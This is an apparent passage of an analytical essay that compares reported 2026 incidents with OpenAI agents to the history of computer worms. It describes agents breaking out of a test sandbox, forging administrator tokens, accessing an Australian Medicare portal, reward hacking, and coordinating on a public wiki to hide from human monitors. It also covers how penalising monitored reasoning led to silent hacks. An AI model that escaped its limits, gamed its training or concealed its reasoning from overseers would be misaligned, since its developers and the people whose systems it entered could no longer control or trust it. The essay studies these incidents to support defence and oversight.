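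Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at a large scale. If it held for the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would remain, and one agent was enough to start the message board. The number might be lower, since fewer agents would see others misbehaving and join in. But companies run far more agents for customers than OpenAI ran in this test.

### The wiki and the Medicare portal

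OpenAI's agents had already used someone else's website as a message board. Nolan describes a report by independent researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, that found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Over about two months, the agents exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page so that the others could continue.

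This is evidence that at least some agents in 2026 tried to hide from people. The attempt was crude, though, because the pages were public and many of the accounts practically named their owner. The moderators could see that something was wrong, but most people learned of the case only when Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI then confirmed it. The edits had stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down.

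An intrusion into Australian government systems left much less for outsiders to notice. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

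OpenAI discovered the access only in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, it told the agency that runs the portal in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says the agent reached four government systems in all. The Australian government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, much as most of the Berkeley intruder's targets learned of him from Stoll, if at all.

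The Medicare case did modest harm, but it matters to the second premise because nobody reacted to the agent's activity at the time. The company found the intrusion only because a more conspicuous incident had led it to search its records. A visible failure can therefore help uncover unnoticed ones, but only if someone has kept records. We don't know how many similar intrusions left no record, or are recorded at companies that have had no reason to look.

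## How attackers learn: malware authors and AI models

The fourth premise, that defenders apply the lessons of a failure before more capable attackers arrive, depends on how quickly each side learns. We can measure this with two intervals, both starting on the day of the failure. The attacker's interval lasts until someone makes an improved attempt, and the defender's lasts until most of the exposed machines have a fix. The premise holds for a failure if the defender's interval is shorter. Over a series of failures, the attacker's intervals and the improvement in each form a learning curve.

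Attackers can learn from other people's failures. For example, someone who reads about a broken worm can write a better one. A fix also has to stop improved attempts, because blocking exact repeats doesn't help once attackers have changed their approach.

### Code Red's missing random seed

The Code Red worm allows an unusually clean measurement because its failed and successful versions differed in only one detail. On 18 June 2001, the security firm eEye announced a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Part of the program didn't properly check the length of its input, the same kind of mistake as the one in finger in 1988. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, and the worm appeared on 12 July.

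Code Red generated a list of random internet addresses and tried to infect the machine at each one. A random number generator needs a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* explains that the first version used a fixed seed, so every infected machine worked through the same list. Each new copy began with machines that earlier copies had already tried, so a thousand copies reached few more machines than one. Fifty runs of one AI model may provide little more information than one run for much the same reason.

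The error was clumsy because it exposed infected machines as well as slowing the worm. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown describe monitoring a block of addresses that made up 1/256 of the internet's address space. Each newly infected machine tried the same 23 addresses in that block within its first fifteen minutes, so they could distinguish infected machines from background traffic almost at once.

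At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version with a random seed began to spread. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. The growth curve that Moore and colleagues fitted implies that, early on, each infected machine infected about 1.6 others an hour, which doubles the total about every 26 minutes.

The corrected worm therefore appeared seven days after the first version. (Moore and colleagues write in their conclusion that the second version came four days after the first was detected, but the dates in the rest of their paper don't support this.) Nobody has shown who corrected the error or how they found it. Two eEye researchers had taken the first version apart overnight on 13 July, and the firm's advisory probably came out on 17 July, judging by its number, two days before the corrected worm. Whoever corrected it may have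 learned of the error from the advisory, but could also have found it by running the worm on two test machines and comparing their lists.

On 4 August, somebody released a third worm, CodeRedII, which used the same flaw but shared almost no code with the first two. It usually tried addresses close to the infected machine's own, where machines were more likely to run similar software. It gave outsiders full control of the machine and, unlike an earlier worm, didn't deface web pages. It also waited a day before spreading, so an administrator who noticed the symptoms and checked the logs from when they began would find nothing unusual. Within 23 days of the first failure, an apparently unrelated author had exploited the same flaw with better targeting and concealment.

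The defender's interval was much longer, and the fourth premise failed here by about two weeks. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the infected machines each day for the patch. All of these machines were unprotected on 19 July, when the worm infected them. About 32% had the patch by the end of the month, and the share rose to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August. Most of these machines therefore got the patch at least 20 days after the first version failed, although it had been available for 16 days before that version appeared.

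### Errors in later worms

The corrected Code Red still contained several poor choices. It was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, so this version, released on the 19th, had only 14 hours to spread. A restart removed it, because it existed only in the machine's memory. On some machines it changed the home page to read "Hacked by Chinese". These choices made it easier to notice or remove, but none kept it from spreading widely, and whoever corrected the seed did not change them.

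Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, was more than a hundred times faster. The number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. A faulty random number generator had crippled the first Code Red 18 months earlier, and Slammer's was faulty too. Mistakes in the arithmetic meant that each copy could reach only some of the internet's addresses. But copies started from different points and covered different parts of the address space, so the worm as a whole lost little speed.

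Conficker's authors learned directly from defenders. They released several versions of the worm between November 2008 and April 2009. To collect new instructions, early versions calculated 250 internet domain names each day and tried to contact them. Defenders worked out the calculation and registered the names before the authors could use them. A version from March 2009 instead generated 50,000 names a day, so defenders had to block 200 times as many. Each infected machine tried 500 of them.

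Conficker's authors also followed published research. They used MD6, a new method of checking that data is genuine, to protect the worm's updates. After MD6's designers corrected a flaw that other people had found in its published code, the next version of Conficker contained the correction.

WannaCry, in May 2017, combined a powerful method of attack with an elementary weakness. It encrypted people's files, demanded a ransom, and spread using a leaked attack that the US National Security Agency had written for a flaw in Windows. The worm first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name, and it stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the name until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it on the first day to track the infection. He then found that this had stopped most of the spread. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea, so an attacker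 with a state's resources had made a mistake that one person could exploit by registering a domain.

In *A Look into 30 Years of Malware Development from a Software Metrics Perspective*, Calleja and colleagues (2016) examined the source code of 151 malicious programs. They found that code size and estimated development effort both grew nearly tenfold per decade. The quality of the code was similar to that of ordinary software, which contains plenty of mistakes, so malware authors seem to have learned to build larger programs without learning to eliminate mistakes.

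This supports the view that clumsiness will last, but it helps defenders less than they might hope. Suppose four out of five new versions of a worm contain a fatal error, and somebody releases a new version every week after the first failure. The chance that at least one works within four weeks is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, so defenders who need four weeks to install a fix would lose more often than not.

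### What it means for a model to learn

A malware author remembers the last attempt and wants the next one to go better. An AI agent usually has neither the memory nor the motive once its run ends. Its underlying model doesn't change during the run, and it keeps no memory of the run unless somebody has provided one. An agent that a monitor catches and shuts down therefore learns nothing from the experience.

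Agents can still learn by trial and error within a run, or from other agents working at the same time. OpenAI records that agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package server at 12:56 UTC on 6 July 2026, and failed each time. An agent got through by another route 35 hours later. That was faster than Code Red's author, but the model itself did not have to change.

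Later agents can do better only if something carries the improvement forward, either training, which changes the model itself, or text and files that later agents read. Training is the more important difference from malware, because it can make a model better at misbehaving even if neither the model nor its developer intends this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If breaking a rule raised the score and nobody noticed, the model will break rules more often.

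A malware author mostly learns from failures, but a model can also learn from successes that nobody noticed. The attacker's interval starts with a visible failure, so it leaves out this earlier learning. By the time a misaligned model first fails in public, it may already have succeeded thousands of times in training.

### Penalties that hide the behaviour

Developers who penalise a model when a monitor catches it cheating, as they will naturally want to, risk also rewarding cheating that the monitor misses.

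Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example of this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any released model, a penalty affected the written reasoning as well as the result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures on reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

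During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks in which the model wrote nothing about what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If we treat the features as a count of hacks, we can combine these figures to estimate how the number of hacks changed. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end, there were 126 hacks for every 100 at the start, of which about 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have believed that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had grown by a quarter.

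The share of silent hacks can rise even when both open and silent hacks become rarer. Suppose a model hacks 100 tasks, 90 openly and 10 silently, and its developer detects and eliminates 90% of the open hacks and 10% of the silent ones. Nine of each remain, so the silent share has risen from 10% to 50% while the total has fallen by 82%. In Google's run, however, the number of silent hacks rose. The report also compares this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused their decline in Google's run.

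Google's result comes from one small run, but earlier work pointed the same way. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up its training, though its discussion of the problem is partly anecdotal. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi says the paper's central finding is that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. He concludes that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the text or method they use to find out whether it is misbehaving.

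The rule has a drawback, because a model's misbehaviour is often easiest to identify, and so to penalise, in its reasoning. Developers who follow the rule must find another way to discourage the cheating they discover. Developers can also easily break the rule by accident, as Google's run shows.

Malware authors have long faced monitors too. The developers of fast16 made it avoid machines that ran any of 18 security products, so they had to find out about those products and plan around them. A model in training doesn't need to do this research if its score depends on whether a monitor caught it, because the score reflects the monitor's result after every attempt and the training process adjusts the model to avoid being caught.

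### Habits from earlier training

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives the most detailed account of how a model can learn an attacker's habits. The company reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the incident.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, used that flaw to access the program, and copied it exactly. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site whose "updated" time showed a particular value, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control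 to change the time. Both agents received rewards for their results.

Most of the cheating was more mundane and involved looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. OpenAI also points out that people often want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to say which shortcuts count as cheating. Still, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often over part of one run that contributed to the main research model. They did this most when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Each time an agent solved a broken task by breaking out of its limits, the next agent became more likely to try the same thing.

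The habit of leaving messages for other agents developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work in groups, using a tool that lets them exchange information, and believes the agents generalised from this tool to other ways of communicating. An agent would write a note to itself or some test text in a shared system. Another agent would find it, conclude that other agents were present and start a conversation, for example by putting answers to test questions in the address of a web page. Training then reinforced the practice. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout the training run that OpenAI examined, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, increased sharply.

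The agents that devised the second message board in July mostly ran the research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. They later developed a protocol for sorting messages, contacting each other directly and settling conflicts between their actions.

The timing is consistent with a learned habit. In the spring, 22 days passed between the first known file that agents wrote to the server and the first message asking for help. After the rebuild, the new board appeared in under three days. But the comparison is rough, because the July agents had more reason to look for help, since their test was full of impossible tasks, and more chances to find each other, since many were running at once. Agents had also invented the first board without any known earlier board to learn from, so a model can come up with the idea without having learned the habit. The evidence from training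 that such behaviour was reinforced by rewards is stronger than the evidence from the second board alone.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports another case, from between the two boards. In mid-June, OpenAI agents that were meant to have read-only internet access found a way to post on the German programming wiki described earlier. We don't know whether they learned to do this in training or thought of it independently. Either way, a fix to one package server would not have affected them.

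### Leftover tools and published accounts

A later agent can benefit from earlier ones without any training. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found material that the earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read. It included a stored signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging login tokens. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators. OpenAI says the new agents' model belonged to the same family as Astra, the model it planned to release next, but had different later training.

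Retraining the first model would not have prevented this. Any model able to read the files could have used them, just as anyone with a copy of the first Code Red could have corrected its seed. Responders had to clean the systems. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Published accounts of an incident can spread its lessons further. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have described what the agents did and how people detected them. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so future models will probably learn from these accounts which activities set off alarms. The messages on the German wiki, including tips on hiding from human monitors, were also public.

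This is the least certain way models might learn. Conficker's authors closely followed what defenders published, but they already wanted to stay ahead of them. Reading about an alarm doesn't give a model a reason to avoid it, though the accounts would help a model that already had something to hide. Accounts that explain why unauthorised access harms people could also make other models less likely to misbehave, and OpenAI now wants to add this kind of text to early training. Developers can also filter training data. OpenAI plans stricter filtering of AI-written data that might reinforce bad behaviour, but removing every public discussion of a famous incident would be much harder.

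Withholding the accounts of the July break-in would probably be worse. The people who protect other companies' networks need them, and OpenAI expects criminals to copy the agents' methods anyway. It warns that attackers will refine groups of agents like these and use them deliberately. That would be misuse of AI and wouldn't require misaligned models, but defenders would still face more capable attackers who had learned from the break-in.

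### The developer's advantage

An AI developer can change the attacker, which people fighting malware never could, even if AI models may otherwise seem like worse opponents than malware authors. The eEye researchers could read Code Red's program in one night, but they could do nothing to its author. Courts could punish an author only after an attack. Morris's prosecution may have prevented a second attempt. Spafford notes that the worm had room to transfer 20 files and used only three, which led people to wonder whether Morris had planned a larger version. But the prosecution did nothing about other people who might write worms.

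A developer can stop every copy of a model that runs on its own machines, recreate the situation that led to a failure, change the training and test the model again. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work with the family of research models involved and locked up their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It has since built a test of how likely a model is to break into systems outside its task.

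Developers can also study the learning process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Antivirus researchers had no comparable method. They could see how malware had changed between versions, but not why the author had changed it.

A developer could use AI agents to try many changes to a model's training and keep the ones that reduce a known failure. If that worked, the developer could correct failures much sooner after noticing them.

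Automated researchers would more easily correct failures they can measure, however, because they can try hundreds of changes and score whether each one helped. They can't score a failure that nobody has noticed. If the score misses part of a failure, the researcher may find a change that improves the score by moving the failure to where it can't be seen. In Google's run, a researcher told to reduce mentions of hacking could have reported a 61% improvement.

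This problem affects how we should interpret encouraging results about newer models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. We would expect this result if retraining worked. We would also expect it if the models had become better at cheating unnoticed, unless the testers could identify cheating from the solutions themselves or had planted opportunities to cheat and could check whether the models used them. The more independent ways testers have to detect cheating, the less likely a model is to have learned to avoid them all.

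The developer's power also has practical limits. On 29 July, six days after OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family of research models, it found another version still in light use. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't retrain the copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies are like the machines that Code Red infected, which stayed vulnerable until thousands of separate owners acted.

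Defenders can also learn less by inspecting a model than by inspecting a worm. Code Red's program contained everything the worm would ever do, so Moore and colleagues could calculate the first million or so addresses it would try. A developer has every number in its model but cannot read from them what the model will do. The developer can observe the model's behaviour in tests and read what it writes about its reasons, but both are less reliable if earlier training has penalised the model for being honest about what it does and why.

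### Comparing the intervals

The two intervals differ greatly between 1988, 2001 and 2026.

| Failure | Attacker's interval | Defender's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | 11 months to the next notable worm, on another network; about 12 years on the internet | Patches available after 28 hours; most sites probably safe within days or weeks |
| Code Red, first version, 12 July 2001 | 7 days to the corrected version; 23 days to CodeRedII | At least 20 days for most of the machines infected on 19 July |
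| Package server outage, 4 July 2026 | About 3 days to a new route out | About 1 day to repair the server; about 16 days until OpenAI stopped the tests |

After the Morris worm of 1988, the history of worms in Moore and colleagues' paper lists one in October 1989 that attacked a different kind of VAX system. The next internet worm it lists is Ramen, in January 2001. Spafford reports that a group at Berkeley published temporary measures within 12 hours of the Morris worm's release and posted patches for the flaws by about 9 p.m. the following day. Their speed hardly mattered, because so few people were writing internet worms that defenders could have taken a year and still finished before the next one. The fourth premise held in 1988 mainly because attackers were slow, so we can't count on it to hold against faster ones.

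In 2001 the flaw was public, the worm's code was on thousands of machines, and its error could be corrected with one change. The time an attacker took to correct a mistake fell from years to a week. Defenders now had to persuade a much larger and less expert group to install a patch. Moore and colleagues found that many of the infected machines belonged to home users and small businesses, and that others probably belonged to office workers who didn't know they were running a web server.

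In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its package server faster than the agents found another way out. The repair took about a day and reached every affected machine at once, because there was only one server. But it left the agents' impossible tasks in place, so they got out again through a different flaw, which took them about three days. Only stopping the tests on 20 July ended those tasks, and by then the break-in at Hugging Face was over.

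These three events are too different to establish a trend. The attackers in the first two were people who could take as long as they liked. In July 2026, the agents that made the improved attempt were already running and didn't need to wait for a new version. The next generation of models may improve on a different schedule, set by how often developers train new models.

Developers could fix failures they know about and can measure faster than defenders have ever responded to malware, because one company can replace every copy of a model on its own servers within days. But retraining can begin only after someone notices the failure. OpenAI took about two months to discover that one of its agents had entered the Australian Medicare portal, and it trained and tested other models in the meantime.

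## What defenders learned after 1988, and how long it took

Programmers had patches for the flaws that the Morris worm used ready within about a day, but those patches did not protect against similar attacks on other flaws. Defenders took more than a decade to organise for the next attack, and in 2024 the US government was still asking software makers to stop producing one of the kinds of flaw that the worm had used.

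### Cohen's experiments

Five years before the Morris worm, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, described computer viruses as a class of threat and tested them. Spafford quotes his definition of a virus as a program that infects other programs by "modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". Others had already written viruses, but Cohen treated vulnerability to self-copying code as a general weakness of shared computers.

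Cohen thought of the experiment on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reports that the virus took eight hours to write. He hid it in a new program that drew a diagram of a user's files, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it, so the virus could change whatever that person could change. Cohen gained full control of the machine in all five trials, in under half an hour on average and once in under five minutes. The attack relied on people's habit of sharing programs, not on a software flaw, and even people who knew about the test caught the virus.

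In July 1984 Cohen wrote another virus for a system built on the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of military rules that stop secrets from reaching people with a lower clearance. The rules let information flow upwards, so the virus could move from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking them. He had never used that kind of computer before, but the first infection came after 18 hours of work.

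Cohen also measured how people shared programs on two Unix systems. On one, a virus that started with an ordinary user would have spread to 24 others on average, in about ten hours. A virus that started in a system account would have spread to 160 in about a minute. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them, so an ordinary user could infect system files within minutes. He suggested that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work.

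After Cohen announced his first results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their machine. The ban also stopped him from adding traces that might reveal a virus and from testing stronger passwords. When he proposed experiments on other systems, a security officer refused to read the proposals, even though Cohen had offered to let staff supervise everything. The administrators had reason to be wary, since other people's files were at stake. But Cohen replied convincingly that a ban wouldn't stop the people they needed to worry about, because those people wouldn't obey it.

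The Foundation for American Innovation warned in 2026 against a similar reaction to AI agents, with governments banning types of experiments instead of preparing for the ones that escape. Cohen's case only partly supports this warning, because he carried out each infection by hand with the administrators' consent, whereas OpenAI's test reached another company.

### A proof that no detector is perfect

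Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without ever making a mistake. Suppose such a detector exists. An attacker can write a program that first runs the detector on itself. If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing. If the detector reports that the program is harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

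The proof does not rule out imperfect detectors. Cohen pointed out that a suitable check can catch any particular virus. His example virus had the number 1234567 in its first line, so a computer could refuse to run any program that began with that number. An attacker who knew about the check could change the number. Cohen also suggested that defenders look for unusual behaviour and accept some false alarms and missed viruses, though an attacker who learned the threshold for an alarm could stay below it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) notes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because a method can work well in practice without working in every case.

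Cohen's argument predicted the later contest between virus writers and antivirus firms fairly well. By 2003, according to Spafford, people had to update their antivirus software almost daily.

The work appeared in a journal as *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the year before the Morris worm. Deliberate testing had therefore revealed this type of threat before any large incident did. But Spafford recalls that few people had heard of worms or viruses when the Morris worm arrived.

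### Whether Morris had done a service

Many people in computing didn't treat the Morris worm as the first of many such attacks. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, implied that it was just a "prank". Others called it a harmless experiment, or a demonstration that the internet was insecure. Spafford found it curious that so many people claimed to know Morris's motives when Morris hadn't explained them.

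Some people thought Morris deserved a reward, and that the vendors and administrators deserved the punishment for their carelessness. The Foundation for American Innovation says several experts told *The Wall Street Journal* they would hire him. A reader of *The Washington Post* called it ironic that vendors blamed Morris for security holes they had shipped themselves.

The history of sendmail's testing option is the best evidence for this side. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had told Berkeley that one release of its Unix system left the option switched on, but the next release still did, and so did Sun's version. The option was switched off only after the worm appeared, within about a day.

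Spafford replied that many victims couldn't have protected themselves. They had bought complete systems without the source code, or had no staff able to modify them. He compared blaming them to blaming the victim of an arson attack for not building her house of fireproof metal. He also feared that excusing vandals who claimed to mean no harm would encourage others.

Both sides have a point, since the worm did get the flaws it exploited fixed and did harm its victims. But much of the argument was about what Morris deserved, and deciding that couldn't protect anyone from the next author. The court gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Spafford reports that by 2003 people had written tens of thousands of viruses and worms, but courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of malware-related crimes. The man who wrote ILOVEYOU, which spread by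 email in 2000, escaped prosecution because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

The Cornell commission that investigated Morris found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, but also that the Unix culture he worked in lacked clear rules on security and on how to report a flaw.

The people who had fought the worm were quicker to see it as one of a class of threats. On 8 November 1988, about 50 of them met at the National Computer Security Center to review the attack, and they spent the last quarter of the day on how to prepare for future ones. Eichin and Rochlis thought the recommendations sounded good but doubted that they would work. They also noticed that no vendors attended, although vendors would have to change the software. The third premise held for this group within a week, but they couldn't apply most of the lessons themselves.

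By the two men's account, most reporters asked honest questions. Some seemed disappointed that the worm did nothing they could film. A few days later, rumours that people were sharing the worm's code led journalists to believe a second outbreak had begun.

### The Michelangelo scare

People who know about a kind of threat can also overestimate it. In February 1991, an Australian antivirus expert discovered Michelangelo, a virus that would erase data on 6 March, the artist's birthday. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* describes how newspapers and broadcasters predicted a disaster for 6 March 1992. They quoted John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, as saying up to five million PCs could lose their data. According to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*, the estimate seems to have fallen to one million by 2 March.

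The virus spread to only a few thousand machines (Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th*). If that means about 5,000, the highest forecast was a thousand times too high. The warnings may have led some people to find and remove the virus in time. But this can't explain much of the gap, because if customers had found the virus on millions of machines, antivirus firms would have had every reason to announce it.

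The scare did some good. Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* credits it with making the public aware of computer security, and notes that shops sold out of IBM's antivirus products. Trend Micro also sells antivirus products, so it has an interest in telling the story this way. Still, some buyers presumably gained protection against viruses that were on their machines. The products helped them find viruses but didn't fix the weaknesses in their computers.

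### A response by telephone and email

The defence in November 1988 depended on people phoning and emailing colleagues they already knew and trusted. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that this "old boy network" had worked. It also wasted a lot of time, as the work on the finger attack shows.

Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out that attack at 8:07 on the morning of 3 November, but his colleagues didn't read his email for more than 12 hours. Two people at Purdue solved the same problem at about 6 p.m., but a mail fault stopped their explanation from leaving the university. Bill Sommerfeld at MIT also solved it an hour later and telephoned Berkeley. A description from somebody at a fourth university reached Spafford's mailing list at 7:37 p.m., eleven and a half hours after Wang's discovery.

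Administrators who had patched sendmail found their machines infected again through finger. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the sendmail patch was not enough, but nobody had published this. Many sites had cut themselves off from the network for safety, so they couldn't receive the instructions for stopping the worm. Administrators who did receive a patch in the middle of the night had no good way to check that it came from Berkeley.

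Attendees at the 8 November meeting recommended a permanent crisis centre, but at first nobody set one up. On 29 November, an intruder used an old flaw in a file transfer program to break into a machine on MILnet, a US military network. Operators cut the links between MILnet and the ARPANET, and two days of confusion followed, partly because the Defense Communications Agency described the disconnection as a test. Spafford writes that this second incident, so soon after the worm, prompted the US defence research agency DARPA to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

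If Spafford is right, DARPA created CERT only after a second, much smaller incident, a break-in four weeks after the worm. People usually cite CERT as the clearest proof that the worm taught institutions a lesson, but on his account the most famous computer failure of its time was not enough on its own. The break-in might have had little effect without the worm before it, so DARPA probably acted because of both.

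*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes CERT's modest beginnings. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, 34 days after the worm's release, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager had found four people to work part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience of computer security, so they took down the details of calls and passed them to experts. CERT's charter covered only the ARPANET and MILnet, and its founders expected other networks to create their own teams.

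### Fifteen years of building trust

In October 1989, when CERT was ten months old, the next large worm showed how little a single team could do. The worm, called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected machines around the world on DECnet, a different kind of network. Experts at several sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their work kept them from seeing that they were all studying the same worm. They duplicated each other's efforts, as defenders had with the finger attack.

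Slayton and Clarke argue that the hardest problem was trust. A response team may need to tell another team about an unpatched flaw, or about a break-in that the victim wants to keep quiet. In 1988 most people who exchanged such information were colleagues or friends. As the internet grew, they had to deal with strangers, some of whom worked for competing companies or had promised their customers confidentiality.

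CERT and ten other teams formed an association in 1990, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. An existing member had to nominate each new one. By March 1993 the forum had 21 participating teams, only five of them from outside the United States. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

The Melissa virus tested these arrangements in March 1999. CERT took calls from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand, and many teams republished its advice. But FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening worldwide, and one person involved recalled that most of the global map was blank.

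Europeans tried a coordination centre from 1997 to 1999 but gave it up, partly because national teams saw it as a rival. In 2000 they started a service called Trusted Introducer, which checked whether a team followed good practice before vouching for it to the others. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. Teams in Asia and the Pacific founded their own organisation in 2003. In 2004, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise, at a time when nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites.

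Automating information sharing took even longer. European teams began work on a common format for incident reports in 2000, and it became an internet standard only in December 2007. By then it had so many options that one responder joked about using it to describe things unrelated to security. Most teams went on exchanging information slowly, with partners they already trusted.

Slayton and Clarke end their history in 2005, when a patchwork of regional systems had roughly stabilised. The delay did little harm while internet worms were rare, but in 2003 Slammer spread in only ten minutes. Even a response a hundred times faster than the one to Melissa would have come too late, so only precautions taken beforehand can protect people against an attack that fast.

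### The same three kinds of flaw in 2003

The worm exploited misplaced trust, buffer overflows and unsafe default settings. Fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford found that all three were still common and in some ways worse.

In 1988, misplaced trust meant that machines accepted logins from one another without a password. The software that allowed this was still available on many systems in 2003. By then, Windows had added a new version of the problem by letting a macro, a small program inside a document, read the user's address book and send itself to everyone in it.

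A buffer overflow, like the flaw in finger, happens when input overruns its allotted memory. Spafford traced more than 25% of reported flaws to this mistake, and thought that perhaps three-quarters of all flaws came from programs that didn't properly check their input. Fifteen years after the worm, people were reporting 20 to 30 serious flaws in widely used software each week. If a quarter of those were overflows, that was five to eight overflows a week. A new overflow was found in sendmail while Spafford was finishing the paper.

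Unsafe defaults persisted because they made software easier to set up and use. In 1988 suppliers left sendmail's testing option on to help administrators who found the program hard to configure. In 2003 a standard Windows installation ran several network services that most people didn't need, because switching them off would have brought complaints and calls for help.

According to Spafford, new viruses appeared about once a month in 1988, while antivirus firms received reports of more than ten new pieces of malware a day in 2003, roughly a 300-fold increase. This is weak evidence about what defenders had learned, because far more people owned computers by then and most of the new viruses never spread widely. The persistence of the flaws is better evidence, because programmers could have avoided them no matter how many attackers there were.

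The worm spared most of the internet because it ran on only two kinds of machine. Eichin and Rochlis drew another lesson from this, that "diversity is good". But by 2003 far more computers ran the same software, and most computer owners were amateurs. Over 95% of reported viruses and worms attacked Microsoft's products. Spafford blamed Microsoft's design choices and poor software quality as well as its market share.

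The fourth premise therefore holds for the particular flaws the Morris worm used, which defenders patched long before another internet worm appeared, but not for the general mistake behind the finger attack. Because attackers were slow, defenders had about 12 years to deal with that mistake, which is more time than anyone now expects to have with AI. Code Red still used the same kind of mistake in 2001.

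### Patches that nobody had installed

By the early 2000s, software suppliers often had a patch ready before anyone attacked. Microsoft had released one before Code Red appeared, and in July 2002 it released one for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months later, but too few owners had installed either patch.

Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured this delay for a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts connections to websites. Its developers announced the flaw on 30 July 2002 and released patches within minutes. To find a sample of affected servers, Rescorla searched Google for secure sites that mentioned each of 10,000 random dictionary words, which gave him 891 servers that used OpenSSL. He sent each server a message that was one byte too long. Patched servers rejected it and unpatched ones carried on unharmed, so he could safely test them twice a day.

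He had expected these administrators to do better than most because they had chosen to run security software, their servers were always exposed to the internet, and the flaw let an attacker take over the whole web server. All the main open-source suppliers released updates within two days. Yet only 23% of the servers were safe after a week, and less than a third after two weeks. When the Slapper worm began to exploit the flaw on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, almost 60% were still vulnerable.

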